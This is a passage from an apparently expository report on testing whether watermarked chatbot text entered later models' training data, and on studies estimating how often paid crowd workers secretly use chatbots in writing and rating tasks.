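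The test must count each token sequence only once. When Sander and colleagues counted repeats in written replies, they got average p-values below $10^{-30}$ for models that had never seen watermarked text. Further training on human text weakened the evidence, raising one p-value from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models can lose a learned watermark when developers fine-tune them on normal text, so a negative result doesn't show that the training data contained no watermarked text.

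A provider could use this test to check whether its chatbot's output had entered a later model's training data. The test would not measure how much that text had changed the model's habits; that requires paired training. The traces might also be weaker for pasted answers than in these experiments, because developers often train a model to produce only the replies, and pasted watermarked text is in the user's message.

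### Crowd workers who use chatbots

The best-known estimate of chatbot use among paid workers comes from an early study with only 46 texts. Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on ChatGPT summaries and on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed. The classifier labelled 46% of the new summaries as model-written (95% interval 31–61%), or 33% (20–45%) with a stricter threshold.

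The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. But the task was unusually tempting to give to a chatbot, so the result doesn't apply to other kinds of work.

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, another platform, and estimated that about a third had used a model (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine conditions. Asking workers directly not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers whose speed or pasted text showed they had used a model, only 11 admitted it.

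Two years later, in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or said they had used AI. That was four of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk. With so few people flagged on Prolific, the true rate there could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The researchers had no independent proof of who had used a model, and Mechanical Turk had problems with careless answers long before chatbots.

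The suspected chatbot users gave unusually similar answers. When the survey asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. A company that measures rating quality by how often raters agree could therefore mistake shared chatbot use for reliable judgement.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model use. Six of those 44 had kept such answers in their data without special treatment. These figures show that researchers commonly encounter the problem, but they don't measure how much of the text models wrote.

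All these studies covered written answers. A rater who chooses between two replies submits only a click, so a text detector has nothing to examine. A company could log whether the rater copied the replies, but people also copy text for other reasons, and a rater who took a screenshot instead would leave no such record.

In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing people a model's suggestions moved their labels towards the model's own, even though people made the final choice. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the model, its accuracy score for some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster. Because the researchers supplied the suggestions, the experiment doesn't show how often raters secretly consult a chatbot.

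*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to score raters without knowing the right answers. The company has a model label the same items, then checks whether each rater's choices help predict other raters' choices beyond what the model's labels already predict. If most people dislike a joke about divorce that the model likes, raters who share the dislike earn credit for it. Someone who always copies the model earns no credit, so the method can catch this simple kind of copying. But some raters may form their own opinion and still submit the chatbot's answer on certain items, and catching them could require many items whose correct answers the company has already verified.
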